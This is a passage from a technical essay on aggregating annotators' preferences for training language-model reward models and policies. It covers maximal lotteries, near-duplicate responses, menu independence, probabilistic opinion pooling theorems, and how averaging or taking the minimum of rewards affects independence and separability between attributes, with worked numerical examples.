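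Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of Arrow's independence condition that applies to preferences over lotteries. If nobody changes their ranking of the lotteries over some set of responses, the group's ranking of those lotteries must not change either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who showed that, under technical assumptions about individual preferences, only one rule combines this condition with Pareto optimality and equal treatment of individuals. That rule ranks the maximal lottery first.

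Maximal lotteries can violate Luce's condition, however. Suppose that red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. If we remove green, red gets all the probability, and the odds of red over blue go from even to infinite. If we instead remove a response that the lottery never picks, the lottery is still maximal, since a distribution that no other beats on the larger menu is also unbeaten on the smaller one.

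Maximal lotteries have other drawbacks. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that a response can become less likely after some people move it up in their rankings. They also note that with two responses, the one preferred by any majority, however small, is chosen with probability 1, so a response's probability jumps from 0 to 1 when its support rises from just under half to just over half. Reward maximisation without a drift penalty produces the same jump.

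### Near-duplicate responses

The responses that distort a ranking may be near-copies of others, since language models often word the same answer in many ways. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a learning method robust to approximate clones if the change in learned rewards from adding a response can be made as small as we like by making that response close enough to an existing one. They prove that standard label pooling is not robust, even to exact copies.

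In one counterexample, 40% of annotators have choice weights of (100, 10, 1) for a, b and c, 30% have (10, 1, 100), and 30% have (1, 100, 10). If we count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, the average win rates are 53% for a, 50% for b and 47% for c. Adding a copy of c changes them to 51%, 53% and 48%, so b overtakes a even though no annotator's preferences have changed. This happens because comparisons with c now count twice, and b beats c 64% of the time while a beats it only 45% of the time.

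A comparison can still depend on the other responses on offer when each pair is labelled with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that a model fitted to majority labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the counterexample, a, b and c each win one contest, and adding a copy of c gives b a second win.

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight and multiply each term in the loss by the weights of the two responses it compares. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other compared response. In their illustration, the space is a square, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added close to the third, the first two weights fall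 to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42. The fitted model then ranks responses by a weighted average win rate in which a cluster of copies counts roughly as one response.

This method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards change gradually across the space. Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on how texts are represented and how distance is measured. If the representation places a correct answer close to a subtly wrong one, the method will treat them as near-duplicates.

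Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted loss on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued mentions of food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average rewards barely changed. The descriptions fell into unusually distinct groups, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim that ordinary data contain enough near-duplicates to cause such changes.

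### When menu independence gives the wrong answer

Stable scores do not determine how a policy should divide its probability among near-duplicates. Xu and colleagues argue that menu independence is itself implausible for such responses. Suppose three responses are guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". A Luce model that gives all three the same reward predicts that the person chooses "dog" half the time when the alternative is "cat", but only a third of the time when "feline" is also available. This is implausible because adding a second word for cats should not make the person less likely to choose "dog".

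Xu and colleagues consider a person drawn at random from a population, but the objection applies equally to one person who wavers between dogs and cats. Some annotators may therefore lack menu independence even before their preferences are pooled.

The example also shows that preserving menu independence can be a disadvantage even when every annotator's choices satisfy it. Suppose a dog lover has choice weights of (100, 1, 1) for the three words and a cat lover has (1, 100, 100), so both follow Luce's model. Averaging their rewards gives all three words equal scores, so each gets a third of the probability. The linear pool gives "dog" 49% and the other two words about 25% each. It violates menu independence, and by doing so comes close to what a population of half dog lovers and half cat lovers would choose.

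The problem becomes more serious when annotators pick from more than two responses at a time and the developer fits a Luce model to their choices. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. If each menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the 60% split evenly between the two popular answers. Each of those gets 30% of the choices and the other answer gets 40%, so the fitted model gives the less popular kind the higher reward. With one answer of each kind, the model would give the popular kind the higher reward.

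Xu and colleagues confirmed this effect with a reward model built on PaLM 2, a Google language model. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones, and simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs correctly. After training on menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it predicted fewer than half correctly and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The three GPT-4 answers had split 70% of the choices, so each received about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30%. Training on pairs with one answer from each source avoids this vote-splitting, though the ranking can still depend on which responses the developer compares.

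### Normalising scores over the menu

Pooling scores preserves menu independence only if the scores do not depend on the menu. A developer who wants to give annotators equal influence might rescale each annotator's rewards so that the worst response on the current menu scores 0 and the best scores 1. The pooled reward of a response then depends on which other responses are on the menu.

The three annotators from the earlier example have reward gaps between y and y' of 4, −1 and −1. With only these two responses on the menu, rescaling gives every annotator a gap of 1 in one direction or the other. The totals are 1 for y and 2 for y', which amounts to a majority vote. If the menu also includes a response z that the first annotator likes as much as y' and the other two rate 10 points below y', those two annotators' rescaled scores become 0.9 for y and 1 for y'. The totals are then 2.8 for y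 and 2 for y', so the pooled preference switches from y' to y.

When rewards are averaged, only dividing by a scale can make a comparison depend on the other responses, because offsets do not affect comparisons of means. The division does not cause this problem if the developer computes each annotator's scale once, on a fixed reference set, and uses it for every menu.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend normalisation of this kind. They note that Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it among his axioms, because he used a single ranking of all alternatives to determine the group's choice from every menu. They distinguish this assumption from his stated condition that preferences over options outside the menu must not affect the group's choice. They prove that no rule can satisfy both while also treating individuals equally, respecting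 unanimous preferences and ranking lotteries by expected utility.

One of the two conditions must therefore be relaxed, and each relaxation leads to a different formula. Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable if every person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options, so nobody ranks it above their favourite of the others or below their least favourite. The response z above is not comparable, since two annotators like it less than anything else. If menu independence has to hold only when the removed options are comparable, the group must add up utilities normalised over the menu. If Arrow's stated condition is relaxed similarly instead, the group must add up utilities normalised over all possible options, on the menu or not. Both results require a sufficiently large set of possible options.

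The argument for letting a comparison depend on the other options comes from an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest may decline the last apple in the basket but take one if there are two. The guest likes apples just as much in both situations, but the number of apples changes what taking one means, because taking the last one is rude.

Peitler and Schlag argue for using preferences over options outside the menu, with an example adapted from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children would get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another. The fifth has a fatal illness and would be cured only under the second plan. If we consider only how the children rank these two plans, the first wins four to one. If we also consider outcomes in which one of the other four dies, a single toy looks trivial next to what the fifth child would lose.

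Sen's example is less relevant to chatbots, because a user normally sees one response and not the others the policy could have chosen. Pearce's example is more relevant, because a developer who pools annotators' scores has to decide how strong each preference is. The developer can judge that strength against a fixed reference set of very good and very bad responses, so that the pooled comparison doesn't depend on which other responses are on offer.

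## Can any rule keep every independence that all annotators share?

No rule can keep them all if it computes the pooled probability of each response from the annotators' probabilities for that response, unless it copies a single annotator. Independence here is the statistical kind and has nothing to do with menus. Two events E and F, each a set of responses, are independent for an annotator if

P(E and F) = P(E) × P(F).

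If E contains the warm responses and F the accurate ones, independence means that the annotator's picks are accurate equally often whether they are warm or curt. The theorems below are about pooling probabilities, but they also apply to policies trained on mean rewards, because averaging rewards amounts to geometric pooling.

### How averaging creates a correlation

The question arose in philosophy. Keith Lehrer proposed that a group adopt a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with weights based on how the members rate one another's expertise. In 1977 Robert Laddaga objected that such an average can destroy an independence that every member accepts. Lehrer and Wagner describe the objection and reply to it in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983).

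The earlier example from Pennock and Wellman, in which both annotators treat two events as independent, shows the problem. If the events are that a response is warm and that it is accurate, one annotator might give each a probability of 50%, while the other gives warmth 80% and accuracy 60%.

| | Warm, accurate | Warm, inaccurate | Curt, accurate | Curt, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
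| Annotator 2 | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| Linear pool | 36.5% | 28.5% | 18.5% | 16.5% |
| Geometric pool | 36.7% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 15.0% |

In the linear pool, 65% of responses are warm and 55% are accurate. If warmth and accuracy were independent, 35.75% of responses would be both warm and accurate, but 36.5% are. Warm responses are accurate 56% of the time, and curt ones 53%. In the geometric pool, warm and curt responses are each accurate 55% of the time.

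A short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose each annotator i treats E and F as independent and gives them probabilities p_i and q_i. In the linear pool,

P(E and F) − P(E) × P(F) = (sum of w_i p_i q_i) − (sum of w_i p_i) × (sum of w_i q_i).

The right-hand side is the weighted covariance of p and q across annotators. With two annotators, it equals w_1 × w_2 × (p_1 − p_2) × (q_1 − q_2), which in the example is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075. Pooling two annotators therefore preserves a shared independence only if one annotator has all the weight, or if both assign the same probability to E or to F. Elkin and Pettigrew state this result and trace it to Laddaga and to Lehrer and Wagner.

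The correlation can be much stronger. If one annotator independently picks warm responses and accurate responses 90% of the time each, and another picks each 10% of the time, then 82% of the linear pool's warm responses are accurate, compared with 18% of its curt ones. This happens because a linear pool is equivalent to choosing an annotator at random and letting that person pick. A warm response probably came from the first annotator, whose picks are usually accurate.

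### Why the conditions force a linear pool

Lehrer and Wagner replied to Laddaga that other methods do no better. They considered three conditions on the pooled distribution P:

- **State-wise pooling:** the pooled probability of a response depends only on the annotators' probabilities for that response, so P(y) = f_y(P_1(y), ..., P_n(y)).
- **Zero preservation:** if P_i(y) = 0 for every annotator i, then P(y) = 0.
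- **Independence preservation:** if P_i(E and F) = P_i(E) × P_i(F) for every annotator i, then P(E and F) = P(E) × P(F). This applies to all sets of responses E and F.

With three or more responses, only a dictatorship satisfies all three.

State-wise pooling and zero preservation already force a linear pool, as Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, shows step by step. Take three responses. Let X be the list of the annotators' probabilities for the first response and Y the list for the second, so that the third gets the remainder, 1 − X − Y. Pooled probabilities must sum to one:

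f_1(X) + f_2(Y) + f_3(1 − X − Y) = 1.

Now let every annotator move all the probability of the first response to the second. The first response has a pooled probability of zero, by zero preservation, and the third is unchanged:

f_2(X + Y) + f_3(1 − X − Y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f_2(X + Y) = f_1(X) + f_2(Y). Setting Y to zero shows that f_1 and f_2 are the same function f, which must satisfy

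f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Since probabilities are never negative, its only solutions here are weighted sums, and the weights must add up to one.

It remains to show that one annotator has all the weight. Lehrer and Wagner use an example that works with four responses. One annotator gives them probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and all the others give them 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. Let E contain the first and second responses, and F the second and third. Everyone treats E and F as independent, because the two probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 in some order and the second response, the only one in both sets, has probability 2/9. If the first annotator has weight w, the pool keeps this independence only if

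(2/3 − w/3) × (1/3 + w/3) = 2/9,

which holds only when w is 0 or 1. Any annotator could be the odd one out, so every weight must be 0 or 1.

State-wise pooling is a strict condition. Wagner notes that if annotators may use only finitely many probability values, such as whole percentages, then state-wise pooling and zero preservation alone leave only dictatorships. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem of Dietrich and List to groups that give probabilities to a limited list of propositions rather than to every possible event. The pooled probability of each proposition may depend only on the individual probabilities for it, and the group must respect any certainty that its members could share. The rule must then be linear, provided that more than four propositions are neither certain nor impossible and that they do not merely form a chain in which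 each implies the next.

### Allowing the probabilities to be rescaled

The geometric pool fails state-wise pooling, because rescaling the products to sum to one involves every response. So the result of Lehrer and Wagner leaves open whether mean rewards could keep every shared independence. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner answered this in 1987 with a theorem that Pennock and Wellman report. It replaces state-wise pooling with a weaker condition that both the linear and the geometric pool satisfy:

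P(y) is proportional to g(P_1(y), ..., P_n(y)).

Under this condition, the pooled odds between two responses depend only on the annotators' probabilities for those two. With five or more responses, any rule that satisfies the condition and keeps every shared independence must still be a dictatorship.

To see why the number of responses matters, suppose that all responses have positive probability. Events E and F are independent exactly when

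P(E and F) × P(neither) = P(E only) × P(F only).

With four responses, each of these terms is the probability of one response, unless E or F is trivial. The equation still holds when we raise both sides to a power and multiply across annotators, so the geometric pool keeps the independence. With five responses, at least one term is a sum of two probabilities. The geometric mean of sums is generally not the sum of the geometric means, so the equation can fail for the pool.

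One might object that many of these independences are of no interest. Nobody cares whether "warm and not long" is independent of "curt and accurate, or long". Pennock and Wellman therefore weaken the condition to cover only a fixed list of basic yes-or-no attributes, such as warm, accurate and long:

if P_i(A and B) = P_i(A) × P_i(B) for every annotator i, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), for all attributes A and B on the list.

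This allows one rule that is not a dictatorship, but that rule is useless because it ignores the annotators and gives every response the same probability. Pennock and Wellman exclude it by requiring unanimity, which it violates when the annotators all share some other distribution. No rule then satisfies all the conditions when there are three or more attributes.

Their proof, adapted from Genest and Wagner, again leads to Cauchy's equation. Suppose that tone and accuracy are independent for every annotator. Curt inaccurate responses come in a long version, with probabilities x = (x_1, ..., x_n), and a short version, with probabilities y = (y_1, ..., y_n). Let each annotator move some probability from one version to the other. Their totals for curt inaccurate responses stay the same, so tone and accuracy are still independent for everyone, and must be independent in the pool both before and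 after the move. In the equation for independence, three of the four pooled terms have not changed, apart from a rescaling that cancels. The last term cannot change either, so

g(x) + g(y) = g(x') + g(y') whenever x + y = x' + y'.

Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this. Unanimity removes the constant and leaves the linear pool, which fails even with two attributes.

The result also applies to pooling formulas other than the mean of rewards. Suppose a developer shifts each annotator's scores so that their exponentials sum to 1, which makes the scores logarithms of choice probabilities. Any formula that then pools the scores response by response satisfies the proportional condition, including the minimum and the mean minus a variance penalty. For every such formula except copying one annotator, some group of annotators all treat two attributes as independent while the pooled policy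 does not.

### What averaging rewards does keep

The geometric pool does keep a large and useful class of independences. Pennock and Wellman call an attribute A Markov independent of a group of attributes X, given a group W, if A, W and X together include every attribute and

P(A | W, X) = P(A | W).

Once we know W, learning X tells us nothing more about A, and no attribute has been left out of account. If this holds for every annotator, it also holds for the geometric pool. The proof takes one step. Each annotator's distribution can be written as P_i(A | W) × P_i(W, X), so the pool is proportional to

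[product of P_i(A | W)^(w_i)] × [product of P_i(W, X)^(w_i)].

The first bracket does not involve X and the second does not involve A, so A and X are independent given W.

For policies, this concerns which attributes interact in the reward. Suppose each annotator's reward is a function of A and W plus a function of W and X. The mean reward then has the same form, so if the reference policy is uniform over all combinations of attributes, the policy trained on the mean reward makes A and X independent given W for any β.

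A Markov network shows this structure as a graph. Each attribute is a point, and a line joins two attributes unless they are independent given all the others. If all annotators have the same graph, the geometric pool fits it too. If their graphs differ, the pool fits the union, which has a line wherever at least one annotator's graph does.

Suppose one annotator wants accurate responses to be warm and inaccurate ones to be curt, doesn't care about length, and picks a response that fits this pattern 90% of the time. Another wants accurate responses to be long and inaccurate ones to be short, also 90% of the time, and doesn't care about tone. The union joins tone to accuracy and accuracy to length, but not tone to length. Averaging the rewards halves the reward gap for each preference from 2.2 to 1.1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, 75% of accurate responses are then warm and 75%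 are long, and the two attributes are independent among those responses.

Across all responses, however, tone and length are now correlated, although neither annotator linked them in any way. The policy's warm responses are long 62.5% of the time and its curt ones 37.5% of the time, because warm responses are more often accurate and accurate ones are more often long. Pennock and Wellman say that preserving Markov independences also preserves an unconditional independence between two attributes if, for every annotator, the two are independent whatever else is known. This example satisfies that condition but loses the independence, so the inference is wrong when the annotators' graphs differ.

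In this example, the linear pool instead keeps tone and length independent overall, because both annotators pick warm responses half the time. But tone and length are no longer independent among accurate responses, where 64% of the warm ones and 83% of the curt ones are long.

The union can also overstate the links. If one annotator prefers warmth in accurate responses and another prefers it equally strongly in inaccurate ones, their interactions cancel, and tone and accuracy are independent in the mean even though they weren't for either annotator. A more practical limit is that the union can gain links quickly as annotators are added. Five attributes have ten possible links, so ten annotators who each have a single, different link together join every attribute to every other, and the theorem then guarantees no independence.

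### When two attributes affect a third

The geometric pool can lose an independence even when all annotators have the same structure. In Pennock and Wellman's example, everyone agrees that two causes are independent and that a third variable depends on both, but the pool generally makes the causes dependent.

Suppose the third variable is length, and two annotators each give 25% to every combination of tone and accuracy. Within three of these combinations, both annotators divide the probability equally between long and short responses. They disagree only about warm accurate responses, where one gives 24% to long ones and 1% to short ones, and the other does the opposite. The geometric mean of 24% and 1% is 4.9%, so long and short warm accurate responses together have a weight of 9.8% before rescaling, while each of the other combinations keeps its 25%. After rescaling, warm accurate responses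 get 11.6% and each of the other combinations gets 29.5%. In the pool, 28% of warm responses and 50% of curt ones are accurate, although each annotator's probabilities make accuracy 50% likely for both tones.

In general, if each annotator treats tone t and accuracy a as independent, the pooled probability of the combination (t, a) is proportional to

[product of P_i(t)^(w_i)] × [product of P_i(a)^(w_i)] × C(t, a),

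where C(t, a) is the sum over lengths l of the product of P_i(l | t, a)^(w_i). This last factor measures how far the annotators agree about length. It is 1 if they agree completely and smaller if they don't. In the example it is 0.39 for warm accurate responses and 1 for the rest. Averaging rewards therefore moves probability away from combinations whose details are controversial, and this makes tone and accuracy dependent unless C also splits into a factor for tone and a factor for accuracy.

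The result on Markov independence does not help here, because tone and accuracy are dependent once we know the length. Among long responses, the first annotator's picks are accurate 66% of the time when warm and 50% when curt. Each annotator's Markov network therefore already has a line between tone and accuracy.

We can restate the example in rewards by setting the reward of every response outside the disputed combination to 0. The first annotator gives 0.65 to a long warm accurate response and −2.53 to a short one, and the second gives the reverse. The mean reward is −0.94 for both responses, so a policy trained on it treats every warm accurate response as worse than average.

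The rewards also show that the original independence holds only when β is exactly 1. At β = 5, a policy trained for either annotator alone would be accurate in 93% of its warm responses and 50% of its curt ones, while the policy trained on the mean would be accurate in about 1% of its warm responses. Pennock and Wellman study beliefs about the world, where two causes can be independent because no mechanism connects them. A reward contains no such mechanism, and tone and accuracy were independent in each annotator's picks only because a preference for one length happened to balance a dislike of the other. Losing that coincidence matters less than the large shift in what the policy writes.

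One way to keep the structure is to pool it piece by piece. A developer could average the annotators' probabilities for tone, then those for accuracy, then those for length given both. Tone and accuracy would stay independent by construction. But Pennock and Wellman show that the result can depend on the order of the attributes. In their example, one agent gives event A a probability of 20%, and gives B a probability of 40% if A occurs and 60% if it doesn't. The other gives A a probability of 80%, and gives B 80% if A occurs and 30% if it doesn't. If we average the probabilities of A and then those of B given A, the pooled probability of A is 50%. If we start with B and then average the probabilities of A given B, it is 48.2%. Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule has this problem if it pools every piece by the same formula, respects unanimity and is not a dictatorship.

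### Should a shared independence be kept?

Laddaga argued for keeping shared independences because they usually express knowledge. In a phrase that Lehrer and Wagner quote, "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent". If all members of a group think that a coin toss has no bearing on the weather, they have understood something about coins and weather. It would be odd for their pooled opinion to treat the two as related merely because the members differ on how likely rain is.

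Elkin and Pettigrew add a practical argument, which they take from Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli. A group whose pool loses a shared independence will find a set of bets acceptable that together guarantee a loss, and its members share responsibility for choosing that rule. But a linear pool is a coherent probability distribution, and bets priced from one coherent distribution cannot guarantee a loss. The group must also price some bets as if the events were still independent. In the two-event example, it might buy a bet on both events at the pooled price of 0.365 and sell the same bet at 0.3575, the product of the two pooled probabilities. A group that acts on its shared judgment as well as its pool would be inconsistent in this way, but a trained policy samples from one distribution, so it has no second set of prices.

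Lehrer and Wagner thought the loss of a shared independence "nothing to get excited about". In their example of a horse race, "a or b wins" is independent of "b or c wins" if someone's probabilities for horses a, b and c happen to satisfy (p_a + p_b) × (p_b + p_c) = p_b. The person is unlikely to have intended this or to care about it, even if everyone's probabilities happen to satisfy the equation. But Lehrer and Wagner concede that independence can matter in advance, as with repeated trials of the same experiment, and that averaging can then give puzzling results.

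Whether a pool should keep a shared independence depends largely on what the pool is for. Wagner lists five things a pooled distribution might be: a rough summary of opinions, a compromise for making a decision, a consensus reached after discussion, the opinion of an outsider who has consulted the group, or one member's opinion after hearing the rest. A summary need not behave like any one person's belief. If the annotators who like warmth also tend to care more about accuracy, the correlation in the linear pool accurately describes the population, and removing it would make the summary worse. A chatbot's policy is closer to a compromise. If every annotator wants tone and accuracy kept separate, it would be hard to defend making the chatbot less accurate when it is curt. But in the example where warm responses tended to be long, the correlation comes from trying to satisfy two wishes together,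 and removing it would mean giving up part of one of them.

This suggests keeping only the independences that matter. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner, 2009) proposes preserving those that are "epistemically significant", and doing so for the opinions a group actually has instead of requiring one formula for all possible opinions. The 2011 version of the paper reports a natural method that preserves independence within any fixed finite family of variables. For two attributes, a simple method is to pool the probabilities of each separately and multiply the results. In the two-event example, averaging gives 65% for warm and 55% for accurate, so the probability of a warm, accurate response would be 35.75%. This violates the proportional condition, since the pooled odds between two responses now depend on the annotators' probabilities for other responses. The developer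 must also decide in advance which attributes to protect.

Another option is to produce a set of distributions instead of a single one. Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* that such a set can represent a group's opinion. If the set contains all weighted averages of the members' opinions, it includes linear pools that lose shared independences. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that a set containing only the members' own distributions keeps every independence the members share, because each distribution in it does. For a chatbot, this would mean keeping a separate policy for each annotator. The developer would still need a way to decide which policy to use for a given user, and choosing one at random for each response would produce the linear pool again.

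## If every annotator scores attributes separately, does the pooled model?

The pooled model scores attributes separately if the developer averages the annotators' scores and the annotators separate the same attributes. Other ways of pooling scores, such as taking the minimum, can create interactions between attributes that are absent from every annotator's scores. Even averaging does not preserve preferential independence, which is a weaker property. Majority voting does preserve it, but the majority's preferences over whole responses may then form a cycle.

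### What the mean keeps

Suppose annotator i's reward is r_i(t, a) = u_i(t) + v_i(a), with t for tone and a for accuracy. The weighted mean is

(sum of w_i u_i(t)) + (sum of w_i v_i(a)).

One bracket depends only on tone and the other only on accuracy, so the mean is additively separable no matter how much the annotators disagree about the value of either.

To measure departures from this, write 1 for warm and 0 for curt, and 1 for accurate and 0 for inaccurate. The interaction

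I = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

is the extra amount that warmth adds to an accurate response compared with an inaccurate one. With two levels per attribute, a reward is additively separable exactly when I is zero.

The interaction in the pooled scores is the mean of the annotators' interactions, so a single annotator can introduce an interaction into the pooled model. The annotator who gave the four combinations scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5 has an interaction of 1. Averaging that annotator with nine additively separable ones leaves an interaction of 0.1. Training multiplies this small interaction by β, so with a uniform reference policy and β = 10, the odds of warmth are 2.7 times as high in accurate responses as in inaccurate ones. Only an opposite interaction in another annotator's scores would cancel the first annotator's interaction.

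The same reasoning covers rewards with many features. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, with personal weights. The mean of these rewards is a weighted sum of the same features, with the average weights. It is additively separable if each feature depends on only one attribute. A feature such as "warm and accurate" depends on two, and the interaction between them would remain in the mean.

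The annotators also have to separate the same attributes. Suppose one annotator gives a point for warmth and a point for accuracy, while another gives a point when the tone suits the content, meaning that accurate content is warm and inaccurate content is curt. The second reward depends only on suitability, so it is separable in tone and suitability. But in tone and accuracy it has an interaction of 2, so the mean of the two rewards has an interaction of 1. If responses are described by tone and suitability instead, the first annotator's reward has the interaction, and so the mean still has one.

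People can use the same name for an attribute and mean different things by it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined whether people who call an attribute important also give it more weight when they rate AI responses. The coefficient for this link was 0.00 when the study measured attributes with text proxies and 0.85 when it used other participants' perceptions of each AI model on that attribute. A developer who checks separability with text proxies may therefore be checking it for attributes that the annotators do not use.

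### Why other score pools create interactions

Suppose a and b are attributes that are each 0 or 1. The reward models r_1 = a and r_2 = b each depend on only one attribute, so neither has an interaction.

| Pool | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Log of the mean of exp(r) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.24 |
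| Mean minus variance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the minimum, each attribute adds no reward unless the other is present. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy includes b in 73% of the responses that have a, but in only 50% of those that don't. Under the mean, both figures are 62%. Under the log of the mean exponential (α = 1 in the family of Park and colleagues), a response that already satisfies one model gains less from satisfying the other. At α = −1, which gives more weight to the lower score, the interaction is +0.24.

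No cleverer formula avoids the problem. Suppose every annotator gives a curt inaccurate response 0. Warmth adds x_i to annotator i's score and accuracy adds y_i. The four combinations then have the lists of scores 0, x, y and x + y. If the pool applies a function f to each list, its interaction is zero only if

f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) + f(0) = 0.

Subtracting the constant f(0) from f turns this into Cauchy's equation, which also required probability pools to be linear. Its only continuous solutions are weighted sums. So weighted sums, with or without an added constant, are the only continuous formulas of this kind that preserve additive separability for all possible annotators.

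Worst-case pooling, which gives each response the lowest score any annotator gave it, can even reverse the direction of a preference. Suppose one annotator gives 1 point for warmth and 3 for accuracy. Another ignores accuracy, and gives 2 points to curt responses and 1 to warm ones. The pooled model scores curt responses above warm ones when both are accurate (2 to 1), but warm above curt when both are inaccurate (1 to 0).

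| | Curt, inaccurate | Warm, inaccurate | Curt, accurate | Warm, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-minded annotator | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Annotator who likes curtness | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Taking the minimum of the two annotators' scores favours warmth in inaccurate responses and curtness in accurate ones, although neither annotator's preferred tone depends on accuracy. This can be defended if the pool is meant to protect the least satisfied person. An accurate response already satisfies the accuracy-minded annotator, so it seems fair to let the other one decide the tone. The defence assumes that the two sets of scores share a zero point and a scale, which comparison data cannot establish. It also doesn't apply to an ensemble whose members differ only by error, because there is no less satisfied person to protect.

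The variance penalty creates interactions for a different reason. The variance of u_i(t) + v_i(a) across annotators includes twice the covariance between u_i(t) and v_i(a), which depends jointly on tone and accuracy. In the first example, the models that reward a do not reward b, so having both attributes reduces disagreement and therefore the penalty.

### Adding up transformed scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider a developer with one reward model per goal, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They call a response good on a goal if it would beat a chosen reference response, and they want responses that are good on every goal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a response is good on goal i is sigmoid(r_i(y) − r_i(ref)). If the judgments on different goals are independent once the prompt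 and response are fixed, the probability of being good on all of them is the product. Its logarithm is the pooled reward:

u(y) = sum over i of log sigmoid(r_i(y) − r_i(ref)).

Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two goals, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, because the second response's 99% makes up for its 45%. With the transformed scores, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

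Whether this sum is additively separable depends on which attributes each model scores. If r_1 = a and r_2 = b, each term depends on one attribute and the interaction is zero. The formula then discourages trading one goal against another without the interaction that the minimum creates. But if one model scores a + b and the reference has a reward of 0, that model's term has an interaction of −0.19, because adding one attribute raises the transformed score by 0.38 when the other is absent and by only 0.19 when it is present. A helpfulness model will normally respond to several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, so such interactions are likely in practice.

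They may be worth accepting. Wang and colleagues compared the method with weighted sums of raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. They used small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum did better both in reinforcement learning and when they sampled many responses and kept the highest-scoring one. It had an advantage even when the policy stayed close to its starting point and had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, which suggests that the gain came partly from how the formula combines goals. The experiment did not test separability, and it combined rewards for two goals rather than the preferences of people with different values.

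### A fixed direction can flip in the mean

Preferential independence requires only that the direction of a preference stay the same when other attributes change. Suppose one annotator likes humour and another dislikes it, and both care more about it in some registers than in others.

| | Humour in casual replies | Humour in formal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | +2 | +1 |
| Sceptic | −1 | −2 |
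| Mean | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The enthusiast always prefers a humorous reply and the sceptic always prefers a plain one. The mean of their scores favours humour in casual replies and plainness in formal ones. Averaging their choice probabilities gives the same reversal. The enthusiast picks humour in 88% of casual replies and 73% of formal ones, and the sceptic does so in 27% and 12%, so the averages are 57% and 43%.

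This reversal can't happen if the annotators agree on whether humour is good or bad, because a mean of positive numbers is positive. It also can't happen if everyone's strength of feeling changes by the same factor between casual and formal replies. For example, if the sceptic's values were −1 and −0.5, the pooled value of humour would be +0.5 in casual replies and +0.25 in formal ones.

The pooled model's preference isn't obviously a mistake, because the enthusiast and the sceptic might well agree to a chatbot that jokes only in casual replies. Compared with one that always jokes, it gives the enthusiast 1 point less per formal reply and the sceptic 2 more. Compared with one that never jokes, it gives the enthusiast 2 points more per casual reply and the sceptic 1 less. But a developer who reads the pooled model as a description of people's tastes would wrongly conclude that some annotators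 like humour only in casual replies.

Pooling labels can reverse the direction of an attribute's effect even when every annotator is additively separable. Suppose two in five annotators care mainly about humour, which they like, while the other three care mainly about length and dislike humour. All of them prefer long responses to short ones and choose without noise, and 80% of the responses in the data are short. The fitted model ranks responses by the pooled win rates in the last row.

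| | Humorous, long | Plain, long | Humorous, short | Plain, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compared responses | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Win rate among those who like humour | 95% | 45% | 70% | 20% |
| Win rate among those who dislike it | 85% | 95% | 20% | 60% |
| Pooled win rate | 89% | 75% | 40% | 44% |

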